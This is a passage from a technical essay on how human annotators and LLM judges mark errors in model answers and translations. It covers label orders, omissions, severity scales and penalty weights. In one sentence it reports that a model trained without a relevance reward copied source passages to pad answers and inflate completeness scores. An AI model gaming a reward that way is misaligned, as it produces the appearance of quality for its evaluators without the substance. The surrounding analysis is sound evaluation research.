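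Wu and colleagues count background information as relevant if a reference answer written by a person uses it. This gives annotators a clear rule, but it lets the writer of the reference decide what is relevant for every other reader. Background was still hard to judge. The researchers trained a classifier to recognise irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent clauses, and it was right about 70% of the time. All 20 of the mistakes they examined concerned background information, and the classifier rarely mistook a direct answer for an error. An LLM judge would at least need to be told who the answer is for.

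Repetition is sometimes deliberate. Under the guidelines of Wu and colleagues, a passage is repetitive if it repeats information from the text before it. Taken literally, this definition includes the closing summary of a forty-page report, or much of the report itself if the summary comes first. The problem hardly arose in their data, where reference answers averaged about 65 words. Dou and colleagues are slightly more lenient, since they count repetition of a topic only when it is excessive. For long reports, the instructions should state that a summary is allowed, though a 200-word answer doesn't need one.

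Dou and colleagues found that GPT-3 repeated itself about as often as smaller models but at greater length, rephrasing one idea over several sentences. GPT-3 therefore looks worse than the smaller models if we count repeated words, but not if we count marked spans, as a penalty total does.

### QA-Feedback: one label per passage

The dataset that Wu and colleagues built is called QA-Feedback. Its questions are ambiguous ones, such as who was prime minister of Canada in 1920, when the office changed hands. A small language model wrote the answers from Wikipedia passages, and annotators marked the errors in about 3,350 of them. The annotators had to keep each span as short as possible and give it exactly one label. If more than one applied, they chose the first in this order:

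1. **Irrelevant:** the span is neither an answer nor crucial background. Annotators do not check whether it is true.
2. **Repetitive:** the span repeats earlier information, whether or not that information was correct.
3. **Inconsistent fact:** the span conflicts with the passages.
4. **Unverifiable fact:** no passage mentions the claim.
5. **Incoherent:** the span has a major grammatical error, makes no sense, contradicts common sense or does not fit its context.

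Suppose the Apollo sentence in the Moon answer gave the number of astronauts who have walked on the Moon as twenty instead of the correct twelve. An annotator following this order would label the sentence irrelevant and never check the number. If the answer gave Earth's shadow as the cause twice, the annotator would label the first mention an inconsistent fact and the second a repetition.

The order prevents several penalties for one passage. It also saves work, since nobody has to check the facts in a sentence that should be deleted. But the count of false statements leaves out the false number of astronauts, even though readers of the answer still see it.

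In QA-Feedback, 76% of the error spans were irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent (very few were incoherent), and 24% were inconsistent or unverifiable facts. Annotators marked irrelevant passages first and did not check the facts in them, so the larger group could include many false statements. The shares therefore do not show that the model was more often off topic than wrong.

Suppose an answer has 20 clauses. Eight are irrelevant, and four of those are also false. Of the 12 relevant clauses, three are false. The answer therefore contains seven false clauses, or 35%, but the annotators record only the three relevant ones. Divided by all 20 clauses, that gives an error rate of 15%. Wu and colleagues avoid this distortion by excluding clauses marked only as irrelevant, which gives three out of 12, or 25%. That is a fair figure for the relevant part of the answer, but it doesn't measure how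 much of the whole answer is false. A model may also appear to make more factual errors after it learns to stay on topic, because annotators check more of what it writes.

Dou and colleagues instead let spans overlap. Each span has one label, so a passage with two faults gets two marks. Their annotators marked one entire paragraph by GPT-2 Small as both off topic and incoherent. Overlapping marks preserve more information, because a single label leaves no record of the passage's other fault. A scoring formula can still count only the most heavily weighted mark on a passage.

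Two annotators independently marked errors in 300 of the QA-Feedback answers. They agreed on whether a clause contained an irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent passage for 83% of clauses, and on whether a sentence contained a factual error for 92% of sentences. They seldom marked exactly the same words. Both percentages are raw agreement, which tends to be high when most sentences contain no error of that kind.

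Wu and colleagues collected the marks to train language models, with separate rewards for relevance, factual accuracy and completeness. When they removed the reward for relevance, the answers became about 76% longer and scored much higher for completeness, because the model copied large parts of the passages. When they gave relevance more weight, the answers became shorter, less complete and less accurate. A judge that marks omissions but not irrelevant material could reward padding in the same way.

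### HaluQuestQA: what experts marked

QA-Feedback covers short factual answers by a weak model. Sachdeva and colleagues studied explanations, which are closer to what people ask of a chatbot. They took 698 questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five" and compared the most popular human answer to each with one by GPT-4. The questions came from physics, chemistry, biology, technology, economics, history and law. Three experts in each field marked about 1,800 spans and explained what was wrong with them. The dataset, HaluQuestQA, has five categories:

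- **Question misconception:** a false assumption in the question.
- **Factuality:** an incorrect statement in the answer.
- **Relevance:** material that could go without making the answer worse.
- **Completeness:** a passage with too little detail, or an answer that lacks relevant information.
- **References:** examples, analogies and links to outside sources.

The first category, misconceptions in the question, has no counterpart in QA-Feedback. One user asked how prisoners become so muscular despite terrible nutrition, and an expert objected that not every prison serves bad food. Experts also had to note whether either answer corrected the assumption. An answer can leave a false assumption uncorrected without stating anything false, so a judge that checks only the answer could miss this error. About 40% of the questions on technology and economics contained a misconception.

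In the category for references, experts marked helpful examples as well as unhelpful ones. One sample comment in the guidelines, for instance, praises an analogy between sound and ocean waves. Subtracting points for every mark in this category would penalise good explanations, so anyone computing penalties from the dataset has to check the comment as well as the label.

Both the human and the GPT-4 answers did well on factuality and relevance but worse on completeness and references. GPT-4 invented web links, and the human writers digressed. The experts preferred GPT-4's answer in about 81% of cases. Newer models have long since overtaken GPT-4, so its comparison with human writers matters less now than the finding that mostly accurate answers can still leave out much that an expert would expect.

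That finding depends partly on how broad the category is. Experts used "completeness" for questions left half unanswered, but also for unexplained terms, missing examples, claims without enough justification and sentences that did not follow from one another. One answer said that diet sodas can contribute to poor health because of their artificial ingredients. The expert objected that such ingredients do not necessarily do so, which is a factual dispute but was filed under completeness. In another answer, the expert complained that two sentences about energy seemed to contradict each other. Some low completeness scores therefore reflect other faults.

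About 36% of the relevance marks covered more than one sentence, compared with 13% of the factuality marks. This makes sense, since a digression is usually longer than a wrong number. But if each mark deducts one point, an irrelevant paragraph lowers the score by the same amount as an irrelevant phrase.

Sachdeva and colleagues then trained the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to find incomplete passages. They left out the other categories because incompleteness was the most serious weakness in the answers. The model labelled each sentence complete or incomplete and gave reasons. It picked exactly the sentences the experts had marked in 37% of cases, compared with 24% for the same model without this training and 25% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. In another 24% of cases, the trained model chose a neighbouring sentence, and in the remaining 39% it was further off.

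These results come from a test set of about 50 answers. In the training data, if an expert had found a whole answer incomplete, the researchers labelled every sentence in it incomplete, with the same reason. For example, an answer about mortgages lacked the disadvantages of borrowing and of paying cash, so all eight of its sentences received the label. This may be tolerable for training a classifier, but a penalty formula would deduct points for the same gap eight times.

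In about 20% of the test answers, the trained model also cited web sources that did not exist. Drawing 20 responses and keeping the most consistent one cut this to about 10%. A second model used the marks to rewrite the answers. According to an automatic error detector, this worked better than a general request for a more complete and accurate answer. On the questions from HaluQuestQA, the difference was less than one answer. On two larger datasets, the share of rewritten answers with errors fell from 18.7% to 16.6% and from 6.1% to 3.8%. Showing the model exactly where the gap is seems to help somewhat, but a general request already achieves a lot.

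### The list of categories changes what a judge finds

A developer might expect the categories to matter only after the judge has found an error. *Rubric-as-Experts* provides evidence that they also affect the search. It used judges based on Qwen3, an open model, to mark errors in translations, and varied how many of the detailed MQM error types the prompt described. The results for the 8-billion-parameter model on translations from Chinese into English, measured word by word on a scale to 100, were:

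| Error types in the prompt | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.2 | 53.6 | 27.2 |
| Short list | 14.8 | 65.6 | 24.2 |
| Medium list | 15.4 | 66.0 | 25.0 |
| Full list | 10.9 | 76.5 | 19.1 |
| List chosen for each translation | 22.3 | 69.8 | 33.8 |

On translations from English into German, the full list raised the judge's recall of human-marked errors from 23.4 to 48.1. Precision fell from 19.2 to 14.2, which means about 86% of the words the judge marked were false alarms. F1 hardly changed.

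One translation of a Chinese sentence rendered a phrase meaning "Chinese and Western" as "the Midwest", and the second half of the translation was also wrong. Human annotators marked nine words as errors. Without a list, the judge marked one of them. With a medium list, it marked eight words, seven of them correctly. With the full list, it marked all nine, but it marked 29 of the sentence's 35 words in total.

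In a separate test, 1,758 of the 1,773 error types the judge assigned came from the list in its prompt. When the researchers shortened the list to only the types the judge had used for a translation, recall dropped from about 0.70 to 0.46. They suggest that each description prompts the judge to look at the text in a different way, even if it then chooses another label. That is plausible, but they did not test it directly.

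The best results came from choosing the list of error types separately for each translation. Small trained classifiers first set aside translations that looked correct. For the rest, they selected up to three of the seven main MQM groups and set how many error types to describe. The method took about four times as long as the plain prompt.

All this evidence comes from translation and from one family of fairly small models. If the same pattern holds for answers to questions, a judge whose prompt lists only false, irrelevant and redundant content will rarely report the missing eclipse explanation in the Moon answer. Adding "omission" to the list might help, but the judge could also report missing content that nobody needed, because the longer lists led to more false alarms in translation.

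### Marking something that is not there

An error span needs words, and an omission has none. Dou and colleagues had no category for omissions at all, presumably because nobody can say what the next paragraph of a news story must contain. An answer to a question has clearer obligations. There are four common ways to record a failure to meet them, here applied to the missing eclipse explanation:

| Method | What the record looks like | What the judge must know about the ideal answer |
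|---|---|---|
| Empty tag | Two tags with nothing between them, at the end of the answer | What is missing and where it belongs |
| Mark on the source | A mark on the sentence about the tilted orbit in an encyclopedia article | Which parts of the source belong in the answer |
| List of missing items | An entry such as "why there is no eclipse every month" | What is missing, but not where it belongs |
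| Expected points | No credit for the point about the tilted orbit | Every point the answer should make, before reading it |

The empty tag works best in translation, because the source sentence shows what is missing and roughly where it should go. Yeom and colleagues give the example of a German sentence about a man who arrived on Tuesday but forgot to bring the documents, translated as "He arrived on Monday but forgot the documents." The judge tags "Monday" as a major mistranslation and puts an empty pair of tags before "the documents", where "to bring" is missing. In the Moon answer, by contrast, the eclipse explanation could go in several places, and two careful judges could easily choose different ones.

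An empty tag also covers no characters, so it cannot overlap with a human mark. The official scoring program that Yeom and colleagues used ignores omissions recorded as missing, so their F1 scores don't measure how well the judge finds such omissions.

Missing content can be marked in the source, since the answer has no words to mark. In QA-Feedback, annotators marked the sentences in the Wikipedia passages that contained the missing information, or only one sentence if several contained it. But a source usually holds far more than the answer should. An encyclopedia article on the Moon covers craters, tides and spaceflight, and the judge must know that an answer can omit these if the question doesn't call for them. This method can't be used when there is no source, as with most questions to a chatbot.

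Wu and colleagues therefore expected the model's response to include an answer to the question if the passages contained one, and auxiliary information only if both the passages and the human reference answer contained it. Annotators classed each missing item as an answer, major auxiliary information or minor auxiliary information (background that is slightly off topic). They found something missing in 75% of the model's responses. Of the source sentences they marked, 31% contained a missing answer, 42% major auxiliary information and 27% minor auxiliary information.

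In more than two thirds of cases, the missing material was background, the same kind of material that made relevance hard to judge. One annotator may mark a sentence of background as irrelevant, while another may mark its absence as an error. Without the reference answer, they would have had little basis for deciding whether it belonged.

A list of missing items can also stand alone, without marks on a source. In HaluQuestQA, an expert can label a whole answer incomplete and describe what it lacks. The judge can then ask for anything, and can always ask for more. The expert on mortgages wanted interest, arrangement fees, valuation fees and the risk of losing the house. Judges can also split the same gap into different numbers of items. For the Moon answer, one judge might write "no explanation of why eclipses are rare", while another might list the tilt of the orbit and the need for the Moon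 to cross the line between Earth and Sun as two items. At 5 points per item, the first judge would deduct 5 points and the second would deduct 10.

Fixing the items in advance, as a rubric does, removes this freedom. Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Like Human Examiners*, propose a framework called WIMPE that has GPT-4o split a reference answer into separate points. It gives each point a weight *w* of 3 (critical), 2 (moderate) or 1 (minor). The judge then decides how far the response covers each point, with *m* equal to 1 for full coverage, 0.5 for partial coverage and 0 for none. The coverage score is the weighted average:

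$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\sum_i m_i w_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

For the Moon question, the points might be what causes the phases (weight 3), why eclipses don't happen every month (3), the main phases in order (2) and the length of the cycle (1). The answer covers only the phases in order, so its score is 2/9, or 0.22, close to its rubric score of 0.2.

This approach requires a complete reference answer. Yu and colleagues suggest that a strong language model could write one where none exists. If that reference also leaves out the eclipses, nobody will notice that they are missing from the answer being judged. An answer also earns no credit for good material that the reference does not contain.

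Yu and colleagues tested the framework on ten models' responses to ten tasks with long source texts, such as answering questions about stories and summarizing meetings. The rank correlation between coverage scores and overall rankings of the responses ranged from 0.34 to 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement. On most tasks, the correlation was higher than with simpler grading methods. But GPT-4o produced both the rankings and the scores, so some of the agreement may only show that it is consistent with itself.

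When the researchers gave every point the same weight on three of the tasks, the correlations changed by less than 0.01, and one of them rose. The correlations therefore probably depend mostly on which points are listed, at least for ranking responses. The weights can still noticeably change the score of a single answer.

### One fault, two marks

Once a judge can report omissions, it can penalize the same error twice. Suppose it marks the clause about Earth's shadow as false and then records that the true cause of the phases is missing. Both observations are correct. If each carries a 5-point penalty, the Moon answer's total penalty rises from 13 to 18, although the answer has not changed. If the judge also records "29.5 days" as missing after marking "28.5 days" as false, the total reaches 19.

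The order of labels in QA-Feedback does not prevent one mistake from being recorded as both false and missing content, because the order applies only to marks on the answer, and annotators recorded missing information separately. Wu and colleagues observed that more than 80% of the factual errors were in direct answers to the question rather than in background. When a direct answer is wrong, the right one is often missing too, so the two records could overlap a good deal.

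WIMPE has the same overlap between its two scores. Besides coverage, Yu and colleagues compute a conflict score, the weighted share of points that the response contradicts. The Moon answer contradicts the points about the cause (weight 3) and the length of the cycle (weight 1), so its conflict score is 4/9, or 0.44. Both errors already lower its coverage, so subtracting conflict from coverage would penalize each false statement twice and give −0.22. Yu and colleagues avoid this by reporting the two scores separately. GPT-4o often gave half credit for coverage when a response got a point wrong, which would reduce the double penalty but gives false answers too much credit.

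(The conflict score has a gap as well. Yu and colleagues describe it as a penalty for irrelevant or contradictory statements, but the formula counts only contradictions of expected points. The Apollo sentence contradicts none of them and costs nothing.)

A simple way to avoid double counting is to count repairs. In QA-Feedback, annotators also rewrote each answer with as few changes as possible. In the Moon answer, replacing the clause about Earth's shadow with the true cause fixes both the false statement and the omission, so they count as one error. The eclipse explanation needs a new sentence, so it counts separately. A judge could be instructed to record an omission only if the text does not address the point at all.

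Most readers would rather have no explanation than a false one, which is an argument for counting a false explanation twice, as both false and missing. Counted once, at 5 points, it would lose no more than a missing explanation. But double counting increases the penalty only for false statements about something the answer was expected to cover. A false remark on a side issue would lose no extra points, however harmful it was. If false statements should lose more points than omissions, a higher penalty weight for factual errors achieves this for all of them.

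## What separates a major error from a minor one

The annotation of the Moon answer labels "28.5 days" a minor error, which adds one point to the penalty. Calling it major would be easy to defend, because the user asked how long the cycle lasts and got the wrong number. That label would have raised the penalty total from 13 to 17. Two judges can agree on an error's location and type but still give different scores because they define "major" differently.

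### Three definitions

Freitag and colleagues describe major errors as true errors and minor ones as imperfections. A third label, neutral, is for matters of taste and carries no penalty. They instruct annotators to mark an error as major if it may confuse or mislead the reader, either because it changes the meaning significantly or because it appears in a visible or important part of the text. An error is minor if readers would notice it but not be misled. An error's category does not determine its severity. A missing comma is usually minor, but it is major in "Let's eat, grandma", because without the comma the sentence means that grandma will be eaten. Severity also affects which errors are recorded, since annotators mark at most five per segment and choose the most severe.

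The definitions that Kasner and colleagues used with the WMT 2024 data separate major from minor errors by how much they affect understanding. A major error disrupts the flow and makes the text difficult or impossible to understand. If the reader can still understand the intended meaning, the error is minor. In one Spanish translation of a story, the human annotator marked "nodó" as a major error. The translation used it to mean "nodded", but the word doesn't exist in Spanish.

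*ERRORQUAKE* (Wang, 2026) considers how far a text would mislead someone who relied on it. Its scale runs from 0 to 4 in half steps, each with a short description of a typical case. At 0.5, a careful reader would not be misled. At 1.5, a reader who acted on the claim might reach a modestly wrong conclusion, and at 2.5 the reader would be clearly misled. At 4, a large part of the response is invented but stated confidently, such as a court case or a book. The scale grades whole responses, so applying it to a single error requires assuming that the rest of the response is correct.

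The three definitions give different results for the Moon answer:

| Definition | What the judge asks | "28.5 days" | Earth's shadow as the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freitag and colleagues | Could it mislead the reader? | Major | Major |
| WMT 2024 | Does it make the text hard to understand? | Minor | Minor |
| Wang | How wrong would someone be who relied on it? | 1 to 2.5 | 3 |

Under the WMT 2024 definition, "28.5 days" is a minor error because the sentence is clear, and the error about Earth's shadow is minor for the same reason. Applied strictly, the definition makes all five errors in the answer minor, including the missing eclipse explanation, and the penalty total drops from 13 to 5. A definition based on whether readers can understand the text is therefore a poor choice for answers to questions, where the most harmful errors are often in sentences that are easy to read.

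*Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) words its guidelines differently. A major error seriously changes the meaning, makes the text difficult to read or reduces its usability. A minor error is a matter of style, grammar or word choice that could be improved. The error about Earth's shadow is major under this wording, but "28.5 days" fits neither description well, because it is not a matter of style and one day in thirty is hardly a serious change.

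Wang's anchors leave a range for "28.5 days" because they depend on both how wrong a claim is and how central it is to the question. The number is only slightly wrong, which suggests 1, the level for a wrong detail in an essentially correct answer. But it is also part of what the user wanted to know, and a wrong claim central to the question gets 2.5.

The anchors also mix severity with the kind of error, since the two highest levels are reserved for invented content. Three experts classified the errors and found that fabrications made up 39% of the most severe errors and none at the lowest severities. The definitions of the levels partly explain this pattern. Kim and colleagues similarly prompt their translation judge to always give invented text the highest severity.

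### Does severity belong to the error or to its use?

Some of these disagreements would disappear if severity were a property of the error itself. The argument for that view has two premises:

1. An error is as serious as the distance between what the text states and what is true (or, in a translation, what the source states).
2. That distance depends only on the text and the facts.

It follows that an error is equally serious for every reader. A judge would then need to know nothing about the user, and if two judges gave an error different labels, at least one would be wrong.

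The objection is that the size of an error does not determine how serious it is, because the same error can affect two readers differently. A child who learns that the Moon's cycle takes 28.5 days, rather than 29.5, has the right general idea and loses almost nothing. But an amateur astronomer who uses that figure to find a dark night next year, counting twelve cycles from tonight's new moon, will choose a night 342 days away instead of 354. That night falls about three days after a full moon, and the sky will be bright for most of it.

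According to the guidelines from Transius, a research centre for legal and institutional translation at the University of Geneva, a punctuation error can have a critical effect in a sensitive passage and no significant effect elsewhere.

An error's severity depends partly on the reader. All three definitions mention someone who is misled, cannot follow the text or acts on it. In practice, the dispute is over which reader the judge should have in mind. One option is a typical reader, to whom some of Wang's anchors refer.

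Freitag and colleagues left out the critical level that many versions of MQM place above major, because its definition often depends on context. A critical error is one that does disproportionate harm in a particular application, and their scheme was meant for translations of all sorts, so annotators would have had to guess the application. They expected the line between true errors and imperfections to be easier to draw. But the astronomer's example concerns that line, so their reason for leaving out the critical level also casts some doubt on the levels they kept.

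An organisation that knows what its texts are for can keep the critical severity level. *Calculation of Quality Mark* (European Parliament's Directorate-General for Translation, 2024) defines a critical error as one that makes the content unfit for use or re-use.

Kayano and Sugawara (2025) argue in *Specification-Aware Machine Translation and Evaluation for Purpose Alignment* that everyone involved in an evaluation should have a written specification before it starts, giving at least the translation's purpose, audience and style. They argue that this narrows the range of acceptable choices and leaves less room for personal interpretation, and they cite earlier studies in which clear criteria and context raised agreement between annotators. When they applied the approach to investor reports from 33 Japanese companies, the official English translations scored lower than those of a language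 model that had received the specification, largely because of the official translations' style. Clumsy style may well matter more in a text meant for investors than in an internal memo.

In the Moon answer, "28.5 days" is a minor error if the specified reader is a ten-year-old who wants to understand the phases, but a major one if the reader is an astronomer planning observations a year ahead. Specifying the reader and purpose is a good response to the worry that severity is arbitrary. But severity is still not a property of the error alone, because the label is correct only for the stated purpose, and scores for different purposes are not comparable.

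The reply is also harder to apply to a chatbot, whose users rarely explain what they need an answer for. A developer can describe a default reader in the judge's prompt and keep that description with the scores. Judges will still disagree about some cases. For example, if the description mentions an astronomer but not how far ahead the astronomer plans, the error could be one day or twelve.

### Two levels are already difficult

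Kocmi and colleagues had professional annotators use MQM to mark errors in the same English-to-German translations twice, two months apart. The second time, the annotators marked an overlapping error in only 29.3% of cases, and gave it the same severity in 16.9% of all cases. So when they found an error again, they gave it the same severity about 58% of the time. About two thirds of all their marks were minor, and someone who assigned severities at random in those proportions would match about 56% of the time. The calculation is rough, but it gives little reason to think that these annotators had a stable idea of what "major" meant.

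The share of major errors also varies between projects. It was about a third in Kocmi and colleagues' study, while *In the Blind* (2026) reports 49.1% among the 561,481 errors that human annotators marked for WMT 2026. The WMT 2026 errors may have been worse, since the languages and translation systems were different. The annotators may also have drawn the line between major and minor errors differently, and the percentages alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

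Annotators also disagree about whether something is a minor error or no error at all. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) compared a panel of three LLM judges with the study's author on 500 translations from Pali, an ancient Indian language. The author found 99 minor errors and the panel found 170, mostly because the panel objected to translations that the author considered valid. The panel found nearly all of the author's major errors. Almaghout and colleagues also report lower agreement on minor errors than on major ones, for both humans and models.

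### ERRORQUAKE's nine levels

Despite this much disagreement over two severity levels, Wang uses nine, because an error count treats a wrong publication date and an invented court ruling as equal. *ERRORQUAKE* contains 10,000 factual questions written by a language model, covering eight fields including law, biology and finance. Wang put them to 21 open models and had LLM judges score the severity of each response.

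Two judges score each response. They are drawn in turn from a pool of eight models that excludes the model under test. Each judge sees a reference answer and descriptions of all nine levels, and returns one number. If the two numbers differ by no more than 1, the final score is their average. Otherwise a third judge scores the response, and the final score is the middle of the three numbers. Scores of 1 and 2 therefore average to 1.5, a level neither judge chose.

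In a pilot, one expert scored 100 responses on the same scale. Wang reports that the expert reliably distinguished six of the nine levels. The expert rarely used the half steps 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5, and the judges used them even less often.

The pilot is weak evidence about the upper levels. The judges gave a score of 2.5 or higher to every response that the expert had scored that high, but the expert had put only 18% of the judges' high-scoring responses in that range. Together with the other reported rates, this implies that the expert put two responses there and the judges put eleven. Two responses are far too few to test whether anyone can distinguish the four levels from 2.5 to 4.

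A larger study had three experts score 519 responses, chosen to cover the range of severities. Wang measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when raters give identical scores and near 0 when their scores for the same response are hardly more alike than scores for different responses. The correlation was 0.66 for a single expert and 0.37 for a single LLM judge. Averaging raised it to 0.85 for three experts and 0.55 for two judges. Humans can evidently use a fine scale with some consistency, at least when several score each response, but the judges were much less consistent.

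The judges were also too harsh. An expert reviewed 340 responses with a score of 2 and decided that 33.5% deserved 0 or 0.5. These were typically correct answers with caveats, answers that used a different word from the reference or left out an unimportant detail, and answers with rounded numbers. Such a judge could give a 2 to an answer that says the Moon's cycle is "about 30 days".

### Why finer scales may agree less

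Each additional severity level adds a boundary, and annotators can disagree about any error near one. Kim and colleagues' judge uses four levels. At level 2, the error changes the wording but the message remains mostly clear, and at level 3 it noticeably misleads or confuses the reader. One annotator might give "28.5 days" a 2 and another a 3. A two-level scale would hide a disagreement between 1 and 2, since both annotators would call the error minor.

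However, disagreements on a fine scale are usually smaller. Annotators who choose 2 and 3 on a four-level scale are one step apart. On a two-level scale they would choose minor and major, the largest disagreement that scale allows. Exact agreement is therefore misleading for comparing long and short scales, because it counts even a half-point difference as a complete failure.

The best number of levels may also depend on what is being graded. *CQA-Eval* (2025) had GPT-4o and medical experts rate clinical answers several paragraphs long. On a three-point scale, more detailed instructions made the model agree more with the experts on correctness but less on relevance. The ratings were of whole answers, not single errors, but they suggest that more detail helps mainly when there are facts to check.

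### What merging loses

Developers often record several severity levels and merge them later. Kim and colleagues count levels 1 and 2 as minor and levels 3 and 4 as major when they report error spans, but use the original levels for the score. Merging can hide differences in severity. If one translation has errors at levels 1, 1 and 3 and another has errors at levels 2, 2 and 4, both end up with two minor errors and one major error.

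Merging severity levels can also remove errors altogether. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (Popov, Negodin and colleagues, 2025) uses five levels and converts 2 and 3 to minor and 4 and 5 to major. *Beyond Prompts* (2026) follows the same conversion and drops level 1, which covers negligible or arguable errors, because MQM has no equivalent. A translation with ten level 1 errors and no others then counts as error-free. WMT (2025) counts critical errors as major, so an error that makes a text unusable receives no larger penalty than an ordinary major error. For WMT (2026), systems that detect errors only have to label them minor or major.

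Wang tested the effect of merging on a comparison of models. The comparison uses a formula that seismologists apply to earthquakes:

$$\log_{10} N(M \ge m) = a - b\,m$$

Here *N* is the number of responses with a severity of at least *m*, *a* sets the overall level, and *b* describes how quickly errors become rarer as severity increases. If *b* is 1, responses with a severity of at least 3 are a tenth as common as those with a severity of at least 2. A low *b* is meant to show that a model's errors include relatively many severe ones.

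When Wang merged the nine levels into seven, the new ranking of the models by *b* correlated at only 0.43 with the original. With five levels, the correlation was 0.16. Wang concludes that users need the full scale, but a likelier explanation is that *b* is a fragile measure. If the expert in the pilot could distinguish only six levels, a seven-level scale should have preserved most of the distinctions the expert could make.

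Wang's main example also supports this. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B both made errors in 58.6% of their responses, but the slope *b* was 0.66 for DeepSeek and 1.12 for Ministral. With its lower *b*, DeepSeek should have made more severe errors, yet the judges rated about 4.3 in every 1,000 responses from each model at severity 3 or higher. Wang's method chooses separately for each model where on the severity scale to start measuring the slope, and merging levels probably changes that choice.

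A simple count of severe errors is less sensitive. Mistral Medium 3 and Qwen3-Next-80B had nearly the same error rate, 58.9% and 59.2%, but the judges rated 7.6 of every 1,000 Mistral responses at severity 3 or higher, compared with 3.3 for Qwen. The true numbers are probably lower, since the judges were too harsh. A two-level scale split at 3 would preserve this difference but would no longer show whether a severe error was a wrong name or an invented law.

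## How much each error should cost

Once a judge has labelled an error major or minor, the formula needs a weight for each label. With weights of 5 for major and 1 for minor, one major error adds as much to the penalty as five minor ones. Only the ratio of the weights affects how texts rank, so weights of 10 and 2 would double every penalty total but leave the order unchanged.

Suppose we have two new answers to the Moon question. Answer A has only one error, but it is major, because the answer says Earth's shadow causes the phases. Answer B gives the right cause but has six minor errors: it gives the cycle as 28.5 days, mentions the Apollo landings, repeats a sentence and misspells three words.

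| Weight of a major error | Total for A | Total for B | Better answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | A |
| 5 | 5 | 6 | A |
| 6 | 6 | 6 | Tie |
| 10 | 10 | 6 | B |

With a weight of 5 for major errors and 1 for minor ones, the answer with the wrong explanation scores better than B, although most people who asked the question would surely prefer B. The order reverses once the major weight passes 6. In general, if one text has *a* more major errors than another and *b* fewer minor ones, the order reverses when the major weight passes *b*/*a*. If a text has more errors of both kinds, no weights can put it ahead.

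### Where the 5-to-1 ratio comes from

The 5-to-1 ratio between the weights of major and minor errors comes from Freitag and colleagues. The MQM guidelines of the time recommended 1 point for a minor error, 10 for a major one and 100 for a critical one. The team kept the weight of 1 for minor errors and tried weights from 1 to 10 for major ones. For each weight, they used resampling to check whether the ranking of translation systems would hold if the sample of texts changed. A weight of 5 gave the best balance between a stable ranking and the ability to tell the systems apart.

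There are two exceptions to the usual weights. A minor punctuation error counts for only 0.1 points, because it doesn't change the meaning and software can easily correct it. Punctuation accounted for about a fifth of all errors in the English-to-German translations, so at the usual weight it would have strongly influenced the scores. A segment too garbled for anyone to pick out single errors counts for 25 points, the same as five major errors, because annotators could mark at most five errors in a segment.

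The exact ratio of major to minor weights hardly affected how systems ranked. When Freitag and colleagues counted only major errors, equivalent to an infinite ratio, one pair of adjacent systems swapped places in each of the two language pairs. The published averages suggest that equal weights would have swapped only two adjacent pairs in English-to-German. The ranking changed little there because systems that made more major errors usually made more minor ones too.

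Other schemes then adopted these weights. Fernandes and colleagues used roughly the same 5 and 1 for their LLM judge. Others added different weights for critical errors. *Unify word-level and span-level tasks* (2023), an entry in a WMT competition on predicting translation quality, gives the weight as 10. *MQM-APE* (2024), a method for LLM judges, and *LQM* (2026), a version of MQM organised by linguistic level, use 25. A critical error therefore counts as much as two major errors in the first of these schemes and five in the other two. Under the older MQM guidelines, it counted as much as ten major errors.

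*MQM-APE* gives critical errors a weight of 25 and cites Freitag and colleagues for its weights. But they had no critical level and used 25, which followed from the five-error limit, only for garbled segments.

### From translations to long answers

A stable ranking is useful, but it doesn't show that the score is right. Word counts would probably rank AI models in the same order across samples, and would separate them clearly. Neither part of Freitag and colleagues' criterion tests whether a reader would accept five minor errors to avoid one major error.

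They were also comparing systems, using scores averaged over more than a thousand segments. A judge of long answers often has to score a single answer, so noise in the score doesn't average out. Kocmi and colleagues point out that the formula was built to preserve the ranking of systems, not to match an annotator's opinion of a single segment.

The five-error limit meant that minor errors could deduct at most 5 points within one segment, so they could never outweigh a major error. Under that limit, answer B would have tied with answer A. A judge that marks every error in a forty-page report has no such limit, so dozens of minor errors can easily lower the score more than an invented finding does.

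Even in the original study, the same weights had different effects in the two language pairs. Only 12% of the marked errors were major in English-to-German, compared with 47% in Chinese-to-English. As a result, minor errors made up about half of the penalty points for machine translations into German, but only about 15% for those from Chinese. A 5-to-1 weighting therefore doesn't guarantee that minor errors will have little influence on the score, because their influence also depends on how many there are.

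LLM judges may use the label "major" more freely than humans do. In the test by Lyu and colleagues, Llama 3.3's most probable annotations contained about twice as many major errors as the human ones, but only about a fifth more minor ones. If a major error counts 5 points and a minor error 1, the model's penalty total is almost 1.9 times the human total. Lowering the major weight to about 2.2 for the model alone would make the two totals match. This would not correct any wrong labels, but it shows that a weight chosen for human annotators may not suit a model.

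### What annotators' own scores imply

ESA annotators also choose the overall score themselves, from 0 to 100, so the ratio can be tested against their scores. Kocmi and colleagues tried many ratios and found that 4.8 to 1 gave computed scores that correlated best with the annotators' own. This is the most direct evidence for the usual weights, though it covers only English-to-German translation.

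A tutorial that the annotators had to complete before they started guided them toward this ratio. It contained a few very short translations and told them to score one with a minor error at 80% and one with a major error at 20%. The major error therefore lost 80 points and the minor error 20, a ratio of 4 to 1. In another example, they had to mark a missing word as a major error and score the translation at 5%, a loss of 95 points and a ratio of 4.75 to 1. Annotators who simply repeated the scores they remembered from the tutorial would have produced a ratio close to 5, whatever they thought of the errors.

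They also had few chances to weigh several minor errors against a major one, because one group marked an average of 0.45 errors per segment and the other marked 1.00. The ratio of 4.8 therefore mostly describes how much a single error of each severity lowered the score. This is not quite the same as measuring whether six small errors together are worse than one big one, as in the comparison of answers A and B.

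### A comparison of four weight sets

Another test of the weights comes from Qian, Orăsan and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models State-of-the-art Quality Estimators for Machine Translation*. They used about 5,500 emotional posts from Chinese social media, which Google Translate had turned into English. Two professional translators had marked errors by how much they damaged the emotion. A minor error changed the emotion slightly, a major error changed it into a different one, and a critical error changed it into an extremely different or even opposite one.

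To compare four sets of weights, Qian and colleagues drew two random samples of 5,000 posts, allowing repeats, and ranked the scores in each. They then measured the similarity of the two rankings with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. They repeated this 1,000 times and averaged the results:

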